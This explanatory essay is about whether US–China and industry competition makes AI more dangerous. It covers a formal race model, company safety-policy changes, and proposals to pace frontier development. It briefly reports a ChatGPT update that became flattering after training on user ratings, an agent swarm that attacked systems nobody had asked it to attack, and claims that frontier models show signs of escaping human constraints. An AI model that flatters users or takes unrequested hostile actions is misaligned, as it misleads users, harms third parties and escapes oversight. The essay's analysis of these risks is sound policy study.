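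Price may matter more than safety or formal standards, as it did for many developers who chose Chinese open models. Masoud, who thinks trust is important, accepts that financing terms often matter more than ideology. But winning on price does not guarantee a profit, as the economist Alicia García Herrero told CEIAS, because nobody can charge much for a model that anyone may run. A company profits from its de facto standard only if it can sell something that goes with it, as Nvidia sells the chips that run CUDA.

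Price matters least where companies must meet legal requirements to sell a product, because a discount can't make up for failing them. From December 2027, for example, companies that sell software for screening job applicants in the European Union will have to meet the AI Act's requirements.

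## Does competing to spread AI make it more dangerous?

If the law requires a test, every company that sells in that market must do it. Without such a law, a developer that spends three more months on testing may lose customers to a rival that does not, or fall behind it technically. Many researchers and some AI executives therefore think that competition, whether between companies or between the United States and China, makes AI more dangerous. How dangerous it makes AI depends on what the rivals are competing for.

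### A race for capability and a race for users

In a race for capability, developers try to be first to build the most powerful system. If they expect the winner to gain a lasting advantage, they see little value in coming second and have a reason to skip any precaution that slows them down.

In a race for users, companies or countries try to get as many people as possible to adopt their AI. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan have this race in mind when they measure success by market share. Companies in this race are tempted to release a model before testing is finished, to make it flattering instead of accurate, or to sell it to buyers who will guard it poorly. But a company that loses customers can usually win them back, and customers punish some failures by leaving. They have much less reason to punish harm to other people, such as a cyberattack that a stranger carries out with the model's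 help.

The two races also intensify each other. Revenue from users pays for the next frontier model, and chip exports may allow more countries to train one. A developer that publishes an open-weight model to attract users also gives the model to competitors, and anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards with further training.

### A model of a race for capability

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

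A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* measures enmity, from 0, where teams do not mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *µ* and *e* both equal 1 for two teams, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent and its expected payoff to about 0.54. Its rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the danger added by a further cut would outweigh the better chance of winning. The risk of disaster is then 50 percent and each team's expected payoff is only 0.25, so both end up worse off by following their own interests, as in the adoption game.

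With *n* teams, the safety level in this case is *µ* divided by *en*, or 1 if that is smaller. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

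Less enmity between teams lowers the risk in every row, and adding teams raises it. Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut its precautions far enough that the runner-up will not try to overtake it.

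Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win with a level just below 0.2, and it would prefer a nearly 20 percent chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore lowers its level to 0.3, which means a 70 percent risk of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, so with the same lead and an enmity of 0.5 it could choose a level of 0.6.

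More competitors can lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters far more than cutting corners, adding teams makes it more likely that the winning team is capable enough to be careful. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

### Which assumptions matter most

The model is useful for showing what conditions must hold for a race to be dangerous, but its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for AI.

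In the model, teams gain less by cutting corners when skill matters more. Doubling *µ* to 2 lowers the risk for two completely hostile teams from 50 percent to zero if they know nothing, and from 67 to 42 percent if they know everything. The model's most important assumption is that being careful slows a team down, but some safety work also makes products better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made ChatGPT helpful, grew partly out of safety research. A team that used such a method would not have to choose between care and speed.

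The model also has a single winner. Burrows, in *Beyond the Space Race*, argues that comparisons with the Moon landing fail on this point because AI development is continuous and has no agreed end point. If a company that comes second loses only a few months of sales, the enmity in the model should be low. A race for users is usually closer to that case than a race between governments that expect one of them to dominate the other.

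In other respects the model may understate the risk. It assumes that the teams know exactly how dangerous their shortcuts are, and that the winner loses everything in a disaster. Real developers may underestimate the danger, and outsiders would bear much of the harm. But the model also leaves out regulation and agreements between teams, which could reduce the risk.

Export controls could affect both America's lead and China's enmity. If controls doubled America's lead from 0.2 to 0.4, an American developer could be twice as careful. But if they also made China twice as hostile, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1, the safety level would stay at its original 0.4. Supporters of controls tend to stress the larger lead, while critics tend to stress the greater hostility.

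### Does talk of a race create one?

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, warned that describing AI as a race for strategic advantage could be dangerous even if no race existed. Officials who believe in a race may see safety rules as a handicap and rivals as people they cannot cooperate with. The rivals hear the talk of a race and speed up, which seems to confirm the officials' belief.

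Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing the "missile gap". By 1961 American intelligence had established that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. The United States expanded its own force anyway, and the Soviet Union then built up a very large one. The mistaken fear may have contributed to this race, but the Soviet government had other reasons to build missiles, including its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis.

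The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) introduces a collection of essays that develop this argument. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, writes that domestic pressures can drive such competitions as much as real strategic need. Verity Harding, who directs the project behind the collection, accepts that countries will inevitably compete over AI, but she objects to calling this an arms race because she thinks the term encourages nationalism and leaves less room for collaboration.

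American technology companies have promoted the idea of an AI race with China for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018, after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, that restricting American innovation would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans at most mental tasks. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

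OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions to the Trump administration for the AI Action Plan, to support requests that included looser copyright rules for training data. Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War" when he was head of Scale AI, a data company that had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022.

These companies' interests are a good reason to check their claims about China, but they do not make the claims false. Belief in a race does not lead to one policy either, since Anthropic uses it to argue for chip controls and Nvidia uses it to argue against them. *Transformer* has an interest too, and discloses that its main funder also backed several of the organisations that promoted controls.

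### Are the two countries racing for the same thing?

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs) that the AI contest has no single finish line or victor, and that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance in technology.

Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years in the technology business in the United States and China, thinks American companies are racing to build AGI while Chinese companies are putting cheaper AI to work in industry. Graylin distinguishes four kinds of race. A simple race has one finish line. An arms race depends on secrecy and on denying rivals access. An innovation race has many winners. A platform race never ends, because developers and customers can always move to another system. Graylin thinks the United States has invested too heavily in the simple race and the arms race.

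He also thinks Washington has chosen the wrong game to describe its position. In a stag hunt, two hunters who cooperate can catch a stag that feeds both for a month. Either can catch a hare alone and eat for a week, but anyone who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If a month's food is worth 4 and a week's is worth 1, a hunter should go for the stag whenever the other is more than 25 percent likely to join. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by deserting a partner who cooperates, so trust can be enough without penalties.

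The comparison depends on whether one country can catch the stag alone. Graylin's stag is artificial superintelligence, and he believes the United States is pursuing it alone and will gain no lasting advantage. People who expect a decisive breakthrough think a single country could build it and keep most of the benefit. Graylin partly allows for this by treating commerce as a repeated stag hunt and national security as a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

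Chinese policy gives his view considerable support. *Transformer* points out that the AI Plus plan does not mention AGI, and that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute to try to build it. The latest five-year plan says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI.

Chinese companies are more ambitious, and their aims may be changing. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that other Chinese AI leaders now discuss recursive self-improvement openly. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Their shortage of chips may also explain some of the difference between the two countries. A company that cannot buy enough compute for the largest training runs has good reason to focus on efficiency and practical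 uses. If so, Chinese companies' goals could move closer to American ones when chips become easier to get.

### Has competition changed safety practice?

The clearest evidence comes from companies' own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. The revision allowed OpenAI to relax these safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

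In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to limit itself while competitors pressed ahead. In both cases a company changed its safety policy to account for competition, much as Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict. Neither change shows that a particular AI model was less safe as a result.

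Some employees think the pressure affects daily work too. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Coxon as saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, agreed about the danger but believed the company was trying its best. Both know the work from the inside, but they could not observe how the same companies would behave without rivals.

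The best example from the race for users is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot far too flattering. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up ratings as a training signal. Some of its testers felt that the update was slightly off, but the company released it because users in a trial liked it. It is impossible to say whether OpenAI would have been more careful with fewer competitors.

Governments often cite the race when they remove rules, but it is not always the real cause. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Sacks said DeepSeek's R1 model had proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard for whether China would do the same. But the Republican Party had promised the previous summer to repeal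 the order, and DeepSeek released R1 only on the day Trump revoked it.

Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing, warned on a website that it would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, and a year later he signed a narrower AI safety law. The Pentagon provides firmer evidence that competition makes AI more dangerous. In his AI-first strategy, Pete Hegseth openly accepts imperfect alignment for the sake of speed.

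The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how Washington's concern in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI turned into a concern about China in particular. A policy aimed at one rival does little about criminals or about an American model that escapes its developer's control.

### The case for competing anyway

Critics can be right that talk of an AI race is exaggerated and still underestimate the rivalry. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leaders will shape the rules for AI, and that their main task is to avoid squandering the advantage they have. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise sees an American lead as the best defence against Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks.

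*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, objects that Anthropic's urgency depends on assuming that AI will transform the world very soon. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026) agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead concerns, and how large and long it must be. Graylin adds that the Pentagon can take over 12 months to approve a model for classified use. If the American lead is only two or three months, China may have an equally good model before American forces can use theirs. Hegseth's 30-day target would remove much of that delay if the Pentagon could meet it.

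One fear about restraint is that it would hand China the lead. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead, the top of the recent estimates, and slow to half speed while China keeps its pace. China would catch up after 18 months, when the Americans would have given up nine months of progress. At any reduced speed, they could give up that much progress before China caught up. But if Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models, slower American progress would slow them too, and the Americans could delay longer before losing their lead.

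Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks competition can also improve safety, and calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When candidates accept a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account, but the mechanism is plausible while skilled researchers are scarce.

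Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to influence others, which encourages them to race too. Amodei acknowledges this tension. A leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but it also speeds up the whole field.

Supporters of wide use argue that it exposes faults while they are still easy to fix. The release of the flattering version of ChatGPT is evidence for their view as well as for their critics' view. Hundreds of millions of people used the chatbot, far more than any test group could include, and many noticed the problem at once. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

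The argument that wide use makes AI safer by exposing faults holds when a fault is visible, does limited harm and affects a model that its developer can change. It fails for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and for dangers such as help with a biological weapon, where one failure could be catastrophic. A company can also reach wide use without a hurried release, by starting with a few thousand users and adding more as it finds and fixes problems.

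### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that the industry slow down and gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

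He argues that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal how dangerous ones might behave. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each leading company lets independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, so that outsiders can check its promises.
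2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states, with ways to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step and has begun working with such evaluators. They change the situation described in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams may know each other's capability but cannot make binding promises about safety. If evaluators report on precautions without revealing how close a company is to a breakthrough, they could make an agreement enforceable while adding little to the pressure to race.

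The conditions on China are strict. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. By the calculation above, even a nine-month lead would not cover the year or two Amodei wants. American developers would need tighter controls to lengthen the lead, or an agreement that made the lead matter less.

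China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. The legal scholar Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib wants Washington to use the threat of "throttling" China to encourage a deal that limits both sides. The Toda Peace Institute criticises the idea of starting with a coalition of democracies, because a closed group will struggle to verify what outsiders do and to get them to accept its rules.

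At home, Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf agrees that competing for market share and investors' money encourages recklessness, but he does not want the industry to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slowed everyone might suit the leading company, which is a reason to have governments set the pace. Amodei's second essay proposes legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.

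Support for pacing goes beyond a few executives. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends using official talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

Pacing differs from a pause, which Amodei called infeasible and undesirable in November. On 6 December he softened his position slightly, saying he would support a pause only if it were global, verifiable and included China (Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026)). He called the chances of China joining "very low", but added that "we should try" (AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026)).

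### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Rivals have made agreements in the middle of a race before. In 1967, two years before the first crewed Moon landing, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty and promised not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, while continuing to compete to reach the Moon.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". China's published record of the meeting is short and adds little.

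Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Nobody has defined a "major" action, and an inspector could hardly tell from outside whether a person or a program gave an order. The two governments also give up little by making the promise, since neither says it wants AI to start a large operation by itself. The promise would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, where humans took part in the decisions. Still, the leaders reached the understanding three days after Washington tightened its chip controls, so competition over chips did not stop them from agreeing on military AI.

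A more practical step is the White House's move to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. A hotline could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it does not slow either country down.

Official Chinese writing on the dangers of AI has become much blunter. On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay saying that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals humans don't expect and even threaten human survival. The journal repeated the warning in a shorter online version 11 days later. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who cautions that the essay may reflect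 the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

The essay proposes that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and build trust before attempting anything harder. It does not call for slowing down. Building trust this way could take years, while Amodei worries about the next six to 12 months.

*Qiushi* also blames unilateral export controls for destroying the trust needed for cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Amodei considers the same controls essential to a safe slowdown. A deal would probably have to link the controls to cooperation, for example by easing some of them as China accepted inspections of its largest data centres. Neither government has publicly offered that. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
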